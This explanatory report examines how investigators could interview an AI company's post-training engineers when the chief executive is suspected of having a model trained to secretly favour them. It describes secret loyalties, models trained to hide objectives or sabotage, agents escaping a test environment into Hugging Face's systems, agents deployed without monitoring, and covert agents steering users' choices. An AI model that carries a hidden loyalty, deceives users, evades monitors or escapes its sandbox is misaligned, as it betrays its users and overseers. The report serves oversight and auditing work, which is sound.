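# Confidential interviews of engineers in investigations where executives are suspected

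## How does an investigation work when the executives are the suspects?

An internal investigation is an inquiry, usually run by lawyers, that a company or its board commissions into possible wrongdoing within the company. The investigators gather records, question employees about what they did and saw, and report to whoever commissioned the work. Senior management can oversee the inquiry if the suspect is a middle manager. But if the suspect is an executive, the people who would normally oversee the inquiry are its subject, and the investigators have to learn the facts from employees whose careers those people control. When the alleged wrongdoing is technical, those employees are mostly engineers.

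In a hypothetical case, an AI company lets an outside auditor examine its safety practices under a contract. During the work, the auditor hears that the chief executive had the company's 12-person post-training team alter its main model to favour the chief executive's interests. The board knows nothing about it. Nobody has yet put the allegation to the chief executive, and the auditor does not know whether it is true.

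### Post-training and hidden loyalty

Post-training covers the training stages after a model has learned from bulk text, which gives it broad knowledge and fluency but no settled way of behaving. Engineers give the model examples of the answers they want, then score the answers it produces and adjust it towards the ones that scored well. These stages largely determine which requests the model refuses, whose instructions take priority and how it talks about particular people and companies. A small group can change that behaviour by adding a batch of examples or rewriting a scoring rule, and customers would not see the edit itself.

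A hidden loyalty is a concealed disposition, trained into a model, to serve a particular person or group. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes "secret loyalties", objectives that favour a specific actor and activate under a private condition. For example, a company's model might give sound advice but slant it when a director asks about replacing the chief executive. The paper found that such narrow loyalties can escape a black-box audit, in which the tester only sends prompts and reads replies. Visible behaviour was also hard to interpret. In samples of 20, the trained models showed the loyal behaviour 40% to 70% of the time, but when the prompts were extreme, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time even without the loyalty training.

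Investigators also need to rule out innocent explanations. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports 5,757 trials in which eight leading models advised a fictional company on investments that cost money now and pay off later. The models tended to favor the chief executive's personal incentives, apparently just because they reported to that person. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) offers three possible causes for models downplaying their own makers' controversies. The company may have intended it. It may be a side effect, for instance of training on employees' flattering internal messages about the company. Or a model given its own identity in its instructions may in effect infer that protecting its maker's reputation is useful.

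All of these could produce much the same answers on a test, so the auditor might establish that the model favours the chief executive and still not know whether anybody ordered it. To find out, the auditor needs to know what the chief executive asked for, who wrote the training examples and what the team thought the examples were for. Records may show some of this, but the auditor needs to interview the 12 engineers to learn the rest.

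### What management normally controls

In an ordinary inquiry, management hires the investigator, selects the documents, knows who is being interviewed and later decides who gets promoted. If the chief executive were a suspect, the chief executive's own legal department would pick the law firm, which would presumably want to work for the company again. Staff who report to the chief executive would collect the training logs and chat messages, and the investigator would see only what they had collected. Calendars would show which engineers had been interviewed. Engineers could be deterred from speaking openly without any threats, because they know who sets their pay.

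ACC Docket's *Seeing Clearly*, a guide for company lawyers, describes a similar problem. An anonymous caller to a hotline alleges that three employees, including the chief financial officer, have been concealing revenue shortfalls. Two subordinates concede that the company took "aggressive" positions but do not think they were illegal. The chief financial officer defends the practice, says the chief executive knows about it, and claims to know which employee made the report. The board's audit committee has heard nothing. The guide advises bringing in outside counsel and keeping the company's own lawyers out of the investigation, because they are likely to have relationships with all the key people involved.

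Most internal reporting channels at AI companies run through the same hierarchy that the suspected executives lead. OpenAI has offered staff an anonymous "Integrity Line" since April 2024, but its own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of potential violations. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the company promises to protect people who raise concerns in good faith. That promise may be enough for a complaint about a team leader, but if the complaint is about the chief executive, the people responsible for keeping the promise work for the accused, unless the board steps in. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece informed by work with AI whistleblowers, Koch (2026) argued that OpenAI's latest firings had exposed the danger of self-policing.

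An internal audit department is in a somewhat better position. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a department reports directly to the board and routinely gathers information through staff interviews. It also repeats a concern from earlier work by the governance researcher Jonas Schuett that real independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies. The chief executive in the hypothetical may well be a founder.

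### Four kinds of investigator

The allegation could end up with any of four kinds of investigator, and several may work on it at once.

A special committee of board members with no stake in the matter commissions and oversees the investigation in place of management. It hires its own lawyers, preferably from a firm that has never worked for the chief executive. If the board gives it enough authority, it can order the 12 engineers to cooperate or lose their jobs, have their laptops copied before anyone deletes files, and have the chief executive placed on leave. It cannot force former employees to talk. Some committee members may also owe their seats to the person they are investigating, which would make the committee less independent.

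An external auditor working under contract gets only what the contract provides. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how little that can be, even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

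A regulator with subpoena power can order people to hand over documents and testify under oath, and can ask a court to enforce the order. In the United States, witnesses may still refuse to give answers that could incriminate them. Regulators often have more trouble learning of the misconduct and then finding a law that covers it. The Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the law requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. A model that quietly favours its maker's chief executive would probably fall outside that definition. A regulator would then need another legal basis, perhaps that the company had misled its investors or customers.

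A prosecutor needs a suspected crime to investigate. In the American federal system, prosecutors work through a grand jury, a panel of citizens that can summon witnesses and decides whether to bring charges. A witness can refuse to give self-incriminating answers, but prosecutors can obtain a court order that grants immunity and compels an answer. Unlike a company investigator, a prosecutor can therefore offer a junior engineer this protection to get testimony about the person who gave the instruction.

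| Investigator | Who appoints them | Can they compel answers? | Who receives the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special committee with its own counsel | The board | Only as an employer can, by dismissing staff who refuse | The committee and the board, which decide what to publish |
| External auditor under contract | The company, usually through management | No | The company, and others if the contract allows |
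| Regulator with subpoena power | The government, under a statute | Yes, with a court's help, short of self-incrimination | The agency, and the public if it brings a case or settles one |
| Prosecutor | The government | Yes, and immunity can overcome a refusal | The grand jury, then the court and the public if charges follow |

The auditor in the hypothetical, who heard the allegation, is in the weakest position of the four. The auditor can question the engineers but cannot compel them to answer or protect them if they do. Reporting the allegation through the usual contact at the company could bring it to the chief executive within the hour, so it is better to report it to directors who do not depend on the chief executive, while there are still records to preserve.

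### Confidential, anonymous and privileged

People who arrange interviews use these three words loosely, and an engineer who mistakes one for another can be badly surprised.

In a confidential interview, the investigator knows who spoke and promises to limit who else learns it. This protection depends on the investigator's willingness and ability to keep the promise. In an anonymous report, the recipient does not know who made it, so the reporter need not trust the recipient to keep the name secret. However, the recipient may have trouble asking follow-up questions, and colleagues may still guess the reporter's name, as the chief financial officer's boast in the ACC Docket example suggests.

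Attorney-client privilege is the right to keep communications made for legal advice out of evidence, and it belongs to the client. When the company's lawyers interview an engineer, the client is the company, and the lawyers should say so at the start, in what they call an Upjohn warning. The company may then share what the engineer said with anyone, including a prosecutor. Privilege also covers only the conversation, so if the engineer altered the model's training data, a regulator can still ask about that directly.

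Privilege can keep an engineer's interview notes from outsiders, but the chief executive might still see them if management controls the lawyers. An outside auditor may sincerely promise the engineer confidentiality, but the auditor's notes often aren't privileged, and a court could order the auditor to produce them.

### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for what an outside auditor should be able to see and ask. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for external audits of the companies that build the most capable models. In an external audit, outsiders with access to non-public information examine the company. The levels differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Audits at the lower two levels may catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud, while those at the upper two are meant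 to detect deliberate deception.

| Level and length | Which staff the auditor may interview | Deliberate deception | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, weeks to a few months | Key staff, about governance and reporting lines | Cannot detect intentional concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, months at least | Staff across safety, security, policy and product | Assumes the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
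| AAL-3, several years | All relevant personnel | Aims to detect most concealment | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 with prompt investment |
| AAL-4, continuous | Staff at short notice, with several independent audit teams | Aims to detect even well-resourced deception | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 with prompt investment |

At AAL-1 the auditor could ask who approves changes to post-training, but would largely take the answer at face value. AAL-2 adds interviews about how decisions are made in practice, which the auditor can compare with the written policy. But a post-training team does not clearly fall under any function on the AAL-2 list, and the audit assumes good faith, which the hypothetical contradicts. AAL-3 is the first level at which the auditor can insist on interviewing all 12 engineers, read the relevant internal messages and examine any decision. Even then, according to Brundage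 and colleagues, an audit could miss "multiparty collusion" with very sophisticated deception. A chief executive and 12 engineers who stayed silent would at least partly fit that description. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections and bounties for whistleblowers who disclose theft or unaccounted-for computing power.

The AAL proposal recommends AAL-1 as the floor for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Its rough cost estimates run from $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the scope that begins at AAL-2 as the most expansive in the literature, to its authors' knowledge, so there is probably no stronger published scheme.

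The proposal is still mainly a scheme for checking companies, and parts of it fit badly when the suspect runs the company. Auditors work actively with the company and let it fix problems before publication, and the full, unredacted report may go to executives as well as the board. This is sensible for an honest company with sloppy controls, but in the hypothetical it would give the chief executive the evidence. The proposal's four risk categories also don't name wrongdoing by a company's own leaders. The closest is intentional misuse, which is illustrated with cyberattacks. Two other provisions would help the auditor more. The auditor should draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without good reason, and employees should have protected whistleblowing channels at the scheme's highest levels.

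### What companies have put into practice

In *The Launch of AVERI*, a post introducing a think tank for AI auditing, Brundage still described audit pilots as plans. That changed in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar pledge.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. An investigator in the hypothetical would want this access if it extends to talking freely with engineers, but the company controls whether to grant it. A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over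 it, and that METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. The point about revocation seems right to us whoever is involved, because a chief executive under suspicion could try to end the arrangement.

OpenAI's programme has more detailed public terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, named four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week exercise, for which Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part, decides on any request for more access, and may ask for redactions before publication. Transluce can report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can raise concerns with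 that committee directly. This direct access may be the most valuable term in the agreement when an allegation is against a chief executive, provided the committee is independent of the accused.

The terms are strictest for conversations with staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors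 can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo's terms also limit how it can use an engineer's account. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement from Apollo that it cannot publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. The rule reasonably aims to keep office rumour out of published reports. Under the same terms in the hypothetical, though, an engineer on the post-training team who was not on the approved list could not have a substantive conversation with the auditor without the company hearing of it. The auditor also could not publish the engineer's account without the company's confirmation or separate proof.

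The scope of the pilot is in dispute. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, accused OpenAI of reducing the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI calls a mischaracterisation. According to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026), researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. Some of the technical access in these pilots, such as access to training data and unreleased versions of models, resembles what AAL-2 calls for, but the interview terms fall well short of AAL-3, under which the auditor, not the company, would decide which engineers to interview.

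## What could engineers reveal about a change to training ordered from the top?

What an engineer could tell an investigator depends on their job when the change was made. The person who wrote the training examples knows different things from the person who started the training run, and perhaps neither ever spoke to the chief executive.

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* counts a loyalty as secret only if somebody caused it intentionally and did not disclose it. Tests on the model cannot establish whether either condition is met. Two incidents in 2025 show how much about intent and disclosure can stay unknown when the company gives the only account.

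### The Grok prompt incidents

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, twice blamed an unauthorised change after Grok gave politically slanted answers. Each time, somebody had edited the system prompt, the standing instructions in ordinary language that a company places in front of every conversation. The February edit briefly made Grok disregard sources that accused Donald Trump and Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, of spreading misinformation. xAI said that a former OpenAI employee was responsible, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*.

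In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that an edit had bypassed its code review and instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the edit was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May but did not disclose who made it, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* noted. The company began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and promised extra checks and a 24-hour monitoring team. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported that xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person had such extensive access or why nobody noticed at first.

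Outsiders learned when the May edit was made and which control had failed, but not who made the edit or whether anyone had asked for it. Nothing in these accounts shows that a senior person ordered either change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI had given a similar explanation in February. That earlier explanation is more of a problem for an investigator because the edit favoured the chief executive, the company blamed an employee, and the public had only the company's word for it. Investigators could have tested it by confidentially interviewing that employee and whoever reviewed prompt changes that week.

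An investigator can easily establish a prompt edit by comparing the two versions line by line, then restoring the old text and checking that the behaviour stops. A training change is harder to establish because the two versions of the model differ in billions of numbers that nobody can read as text. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity* that security tools can flag modified code, whereas tampered training data can bias a model and leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final system". They want companies to keep tamper-proof logs and auditable records of what data they used and where it came from. Investigators need engineers to explain such records, and if a company hasn't kept them, the engineers' memories may be most of the evidence.

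### Who sees what in post-training

Companies divide post-training work differently, and in a team of 12 one person may well do two or three of the jobs described here.

The staff who write the behaviour specification, which describes how the model should act, can tell an investigator whether anyone proposed a rule about the chief executive or asked to keep a rule out of the document. Data staff turn the specification into example conversations and supervise preference labelling, in which people or other models compare two answers and mark the better one. They would be the most likely to notice if a batch of examples treated the chief executive differently from the heads of other companies.

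Designers of graders and rewards write the rules or build the models that score answers during training. A scoring rule often has effects its author did not foresee. For example, a rule meant to stop the model repeating rumours about real people could also make it less likely to criticise its maker's chief executive. An investigator could not tell from the rule alone whether that effect was intended, so the designer's account of why the rule exists is important evidence.

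The engineer who launches a training run uses a configuration file that lists the starting model, the data and the graders. That engineer may not have read any of the data, but can connect a suspicious batch to a particular version of the model. Evaluators then test that version, and they might remember an odd result, a test that a manager told them to drop, or a model that changed after they finished testing it.

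*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that people still decide whether to release a model to customers, usually senior people such as chief scientists, chief executives and members of safety committees. The person who approved the release may therefore be a suspect, in which case whoever prepared the documents for that decision is the better witness.

Infrastructure staff and log custodians probably know the least about how the model behaves, but they can find out who opened which files. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that senior executives and technical leads can bypass security and monitoring requirements. A chief executive who wanted to bypass them would probably have to ask a custodian.

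| Role | What they would see | What they could only infer | Record that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the behaviour specification | Proposed rules, and requests to leave one unwritten | Whether training followed the document | Drafts, comments and version history |
| Data and preference-label staff | The examples, the labelling instructions and who requested them | What a batch was for, if the request gave no reason | Request tickets, labelling guidelines and data-provenance records |
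| Designer of graders and rewards | Changes to scoring, including exceptions for named people | How far a rule changed the finished model | Code history, and scores from before and after |
| Person who launches runs | Which data, graders and starting model went into a run | What the data contained and who wanted it there | Run configuration and job log |
| Evaluator | Odd results, cancelled tests and late changes of model | What caused an odd result | Raw test outputs, marked with the version tested |
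| Release approver | The case for release and any waived checks | Whether the summary left something out | Sign-off record and supporting papers |
| Infrastructure or log custodian | Access, deletions and requests to suspend logging | What people did with the files they opened | Access logs, in a copy that executives cannot edit |

Someone may also have reviewed the change, and investigators could interview that person. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that developers disclose what share of changes to their training pipelines a human expert reviews, and by what methods. An investigator should ask about this early. If a company normally reviews every change and nobody reviewed this one, somebody should be able to explain why.

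### Four kinds of testimony

An engineer in any of these jobs might have heard the order, done part of the work without knowing its purpose, noticed an exception to normal procedure, or heard about the change from others. Witnesses often mix these kinds of knowledge in a single answer, so the investigator has to separate them.

Only someone who heard the order can give direct evidence of what the chief executive wanted, as an engineer did about a code change at the crypto exchange FTX. The exact words matter because "Stop it repeating that rumour about me" and "make it take my side against the board" could both reach the team as "fix how it talks about the boss". An engineer who received the instruction through a manager can testify only to what the manager said, and managers sometimes invoke the chief executive to get their own requests done faster.

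An engineer who did part of the work can usually describe that part precisely. Suppose one of the 12 wrote 400 sample conversations about boardroom disputes for a ticket labelled "executive tone". That gives the investigator a date, a file and the name of whoever opened the ticket. It does not prove a plot, and the engineer may have thought the task dull but ordinary. The investigator should find out what the engineer believed at the time, because hearing the allegation can make innocent work look sinister even to the person who did it.

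Engineers know their own procedures well, so they tend to notice when somebody skips one. A run might have jumped the queue, or a restricted data set might have had no named owner. xAI described such an exception in its account of the May incident. A witness can report a skipped step without guessing at anyone's motive, and the investigator can check the testimony against records. But teams in a hurry skip steps for many reasons, so the investigator also needs to know how often it happens.

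Hearsay is useful mainly for finding better witnesses. The auditor in the hypothetical has only hearsay so far, so the next step is to trace the story back from person to person until the auditor finds either someone who saw or heard something firsthand or a source already counted.

### Fewer witnesses and more transcripts

In a compartmentalised project, each person learns only what their own task requires. AI companies have legitimate reasons to work this way, such as keeping unreleased models and methods from competitors and spies, but it leaves fewer people who know what the work is for. In the hypothetical, perhaps one engineer heard the order, three did parts of the work and two noticed something odd. The other six would truthfully deny all knowledge whether or not the allegation was true, so their denials would be very weak evidence against it. The investigator would have to work out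 what happened from people who mostly do not know that they have relevant information.

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, further reduce the number of witnesses. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected from the companies, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of November 2026. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. Agents can also generate training data and supply the scores in post-training. Work that once involved four or five engineers might now involve one engineer and a set of agents, so the chief executive could have only one human witness to pressure or pay off.

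Human review does not make up the difference. Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that human reviewers see less than 0.01% of agent activity. Companies have also reported that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand, so an engineer whose name is on a change may honestly be unable to explain it. An approver's memory could also mislead. In one trial that the report cites, people whose AI agent had a covert assignment to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. Presumably many of them would have described the choice as their own.

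AI agents leave transcripts. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that anyone who used an automated AI researcher to instil a secret loyalty would have to instruct it in more or less natural language, specifically enough to direct the work. It concludes that defenders need to monitor only the messages between people and agents. Such a message could be better evidence of an order than an engineer's recollection, since it preserves the exact words and the time.

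The argument works best if the person with the motive typed the message. If the chief executive gave the order to an engineer in a corridor, the transcript would contain only the engineer's version, and the investigator would still need the engineer to explain where the order came from. The transcripts may also have gaps. Anthropic's monitoring figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI monitors most but not all of its deployment settings. OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. An investigator should therefore ask the log custodians at the start how long the company keeps agent transcripts and who can delete them.

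### Innocent explanations

Even a complete set of transcripts could record something lawful, because a chief executive is generally entitled to decide how the company's product behaves. For example, a company might publish a rule that its model will not speculate about the private lives of its leaders. The model would then treat the chief executive specially, but everyone could see that. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, distinguish such overt loyalties from secret ones and suggest that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with the overt ones.

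A decision is harder to assess when the chief executive had the authority to make it but nobody wrote it down. Engineers can help by listing who else knew. The missing paperwork may be sloppiness if the request also went to the legal, communications and product teams, but it is much harder to explain innocently if the request came with an instruction not to tell the board.

The change an engineer reports may also be part of an experiment, because AI researchers deliberately train misbehaving models to find out whether their tests can catch them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's auditing methods on models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviours. Some subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, and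 others give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. An engineer who found the training data for one of these models in a shared folder, without the project description, could sincerely but mistakenly report a conspiracy.

The investigator can usually check this explanation. A real experiment should have a research plan that predates the work, colleagues who discussed the results, and a model that never became part of a product. The word "experiment" on a ticket proves little, because someone hiding an improper project might well choose it. The person who launched the runs could be the most useful witness, because they can trace whether anything customers later used was built from the experimental model.

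There may also have been no order. If the slant was an accident of training, two engineers who each saw part of it could easily persuade each other that somebody had planned it.

### How much do several accounts prove together?

Bayes' rule shows how an investigator could combine uncertain accounts. It starts from the odds that the allegation is true and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the allegation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the allegation is false:

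new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the auditor gives the allegation a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, before an engineer describes the order. Suppose also that 40% of engineers in this position would give such an account if the allegation were true, and 10% would give one if it were false, through misunderstanding or a grudge. The account is then four times as likely if the allegation is true, so the odds rise to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%.

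A second engineer gives an equally strong account. If they learned of the order separately, the auditor can multiply the odds by 4 again, which raises the probability to about 46%. But if both engineers are repeating what the same colleague told them, the second account adds no evidence, and the probability stays at about 17%. The auditor then finds a matching log entry that would be 20 times as likely if the allegation were true as if it were false. Combined with two independent accounts, the entry raises the odds to 320 to 19, a probability of about 94%.

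| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any interview | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Two witnesses who repeat one source | 4 to 19 | About 17% |
| Two independent witnesses | 16 to 19 | About 46% |
| Two witnesses who repeat one source, and the log | 80 to 19 | About 81% |
| Two independent witnesses, and the log | 320 to 19 | About 94% |

These ratios are illustrative, and real ones would be hard to estimate. Members of a 12-person team talk to each other, so most pairs of accounts would be only partly independent and would give a probability between 17% and 46%. With a prior of 1% instead, the same two independent accounts and log would give about 76%.

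The ratio of 20 for the log is the most doubtful number. It might suit an entry showing that somebody waived review on the chief executive's authority, if the date of the waiver matched the one both witnesses gave before either had seen the entry. A log that shows only that a training run took place is weaker evidence, because an innocent project would have produced one too. With a ratio of 2 for that log, the final figure falls from 94% to about 63%.

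Outside assessors have already combined interviews with records. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). An earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report also drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

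Fifteen interviews in 11 weeks suggest that interviewing all 12 members of a post-training team is feasible. But those interviews covered a much less sensitive subject, and Anthropic was cooperating. Even then, the company redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. If the chief executive were under investigation, the published report might never include the log entry that raised the auditor's estimate from 46% to 94%.

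### Using testimony to direct technical tests

An auditor can also learn from interviews what to test for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues set up a game in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. They trained the model to pursue high scores from its grading system in unintended ways, and then to hide this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Simply asking the model did not work under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, could help to recover the objective.

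Later work has automated part of the search. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that uncovered seven of ten behaviours that Anthropic researchers had implanted in test models. Treutlein and colleagues report that a person working with an automated agent identified three saboteur models without wrongly flagging two benign ones. Those saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so this was an easier problem than the one in the hypothetical.

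Sheshadri and colleagues tested an automated investigator on models trained not to confess. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model's hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts, and the best additional tool raised this to 58%. On the models hardest to audit, the average across tools was 22.2%. The investigator often had relevant evidence but failed to interpret it correctly. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that finding the right hypothesis among many possibilities is hard, although checking one is easy.

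An engineer could help most by describing a change to training. Without help, the investigator rarely discovered that some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When it had a tool that prompted the models to write the user's side of a conversation, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the models produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. An engineer who had seen the training examples could have given the same clue in one sentence.

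The experiments in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* suggest roughly how much such clues help an auditor. Five simple prompting techniques detected nothing when the auditor did not know whom the loyalty served, even if the auditor knew what triggered it. Once the auditor knew the beneficiary's name, the best technique detected the loyalty in 17% of responses from one model, though many combinations of model and technique still detected nothing. The auditor in the hypothetical already has a name, and the engineers could add the circumstances in which the favouritism is supposed to appear and the form it takes.

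A good test would also repeat the prompts with other names, because an auditor could otherwise mistake a model that would favour anyone for a loyal one. When the researchers did this for one model, knowing both the beneficiary and the trigger, the techniques produced loyal behaviour in 18% of responses for the true beneficiary and 4% to 8% for four alternatives.

Testimony also makes the search more manageable. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority beneficiaries. An auditor who paired each of them with 40 possible triggers and ran 20 test conversations per pair would need 20,000 conversations. If an engineer could narrow this to one beneficiary and two triggers, the auditor could add four other names for comparison and need only 200.

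An engineer who can point to the training data may be even more valuable. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, an AI monitor rated random samples of 100 training conversations for how concerning they looked. When one in eight conversations was planted, five of the seven that got the highest rating were planted ones. When about one in 32 was planted, only one of the three with the highest rating was. These planted conversations encouraged political violence and similar extremes, which should be fairly easy for a monitor to spot. Advice that slightly favored a chief executive would look far more ordinary, so an auditor would probably need an engineer to identify the planted data.

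The person who launched the runs can also identify the last version of the model before the suspected change. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after additional training, and inferred what that training was about much more accurately than it could by prompting alone. Without this person's help, an auditor could spend weeks comparing the wrong versions.

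If a test then finds nothing, the auditor should lower the probability only a little. Suppose an audit would catch half of all real loyalties and never raise a false alarm. A clean result would have a likelihood ratio of one half and would lower the 94% in the earlier example to about 89%.

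## In what order are people interviewed, and how are they questioned?

Fraud examiners, who investigate suspected dishonesty inside organisations, usually secure the records first, then interview neutral witnesses, people who can corroborate particular facts, possible participants and finally the suspect, in that order. This works best if the suspect does not hear about the investigation until near the end, but a chief executive may well hear of it by the second day.

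### The standard order

Investigators secure records first because they are the easiest evidence to lose. According to *Planning and Conducting a Fraud Examination* (2026), part of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' manual, suspects who learn of an investigation often try to destroy evidence, and companies routinely delete electronic data to free up storage. A company should therefore switch off automatic deletion and issue a litigation hold, an instruction not to destroy anything that might be relevant. In the hypothetical, the records most at risk would be job logs, chat messages and AI agent transcripts.

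A neutral witness has no part in the matter. At an AI company, this could be an engineer from another team who explains how the company normally approves a training run. Neutral witnesses have little reason to distort their answers, and they teach the investigator the ordinary procedure, which makes exceptions easier to recognise. ACFE suggests starting with the people who know least. An investigator's early questions tend to be clumsy, so it makes sense to ask them of people whose answers matter less.

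Corroborating witnesses are typically colleagues or subordinates who took no part but can confirm a date, a meeting or who gave whom a file. The investigator can check a participant's account against their answers. The investigator then interviews possible participants, from the least culpable to the most. The main suspect comes last because, as ACFE founder Joseph Wells wrote in a 2003 article in the Journal of Accountancy, the more evidence an investigator has already gathered, including a statement from a co-conspirator, the more likely the main suspect is to confess. According to the training slides *The Fraud Examiner's Tool Kit*, private examiners, unlike prosecutors, may not promise leniency in return for such a statement, and a promise might invalidate any admission it produced.

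Investigators interview the suspect last because by then they know enough to ask the critical questions and judge the answers. *Step Nine*, part of an online guide by the International Anti-Corruption Resource Center, points out that the interview is useful even without a confession, since it reveals the suspect's defences while there is still time to check them.

The order also protects people who have done nothing wrong. ACFE tells examiners to look for evidence both for and against fraud. If a neutral witness can show that the suspicious training data belonged to a documented experiment, the investigator may never have to accuse anyone.

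### What goes wrong when the suspect is an executive

Interviewing 12 engineers at two a day takes six working days, which gives the chief executive time to influence the later interviews. If an engineer's manager asks on the first evening what the interview was about, the chief executive may hear of it by the next morning and call a team meeting to "get the facts straight". Even if the meeting is well meant, the ten engineers who have not yet been interviewed can no longer give independent accounts, so their agreement would prove much less. Logs may also be deleted in that time. If the company keeps a type of log for 30 days and somebody made the change under investigation 28 days before the first interview, the log will be gone before the investigator has interviewed half the team.

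Even the litigation hold can reveal the investigation, because it normally involves notifying everyone who might have relevant records. A special committee could avoid this by first having outside specialists stop any deletion of records and copy the data, then sending the notice when the interviews begin.

Investigators could also ask each engineer not to discuss the interview. In the United States a blanket ban may violate labour law, so ACFE recommends documenting why the particular case needs confidentiality, for instance because witnesses might fabricate testimony. A request will not stop everyone from talking, so investigators also need other ways to question people before they hear about earlier interviews.

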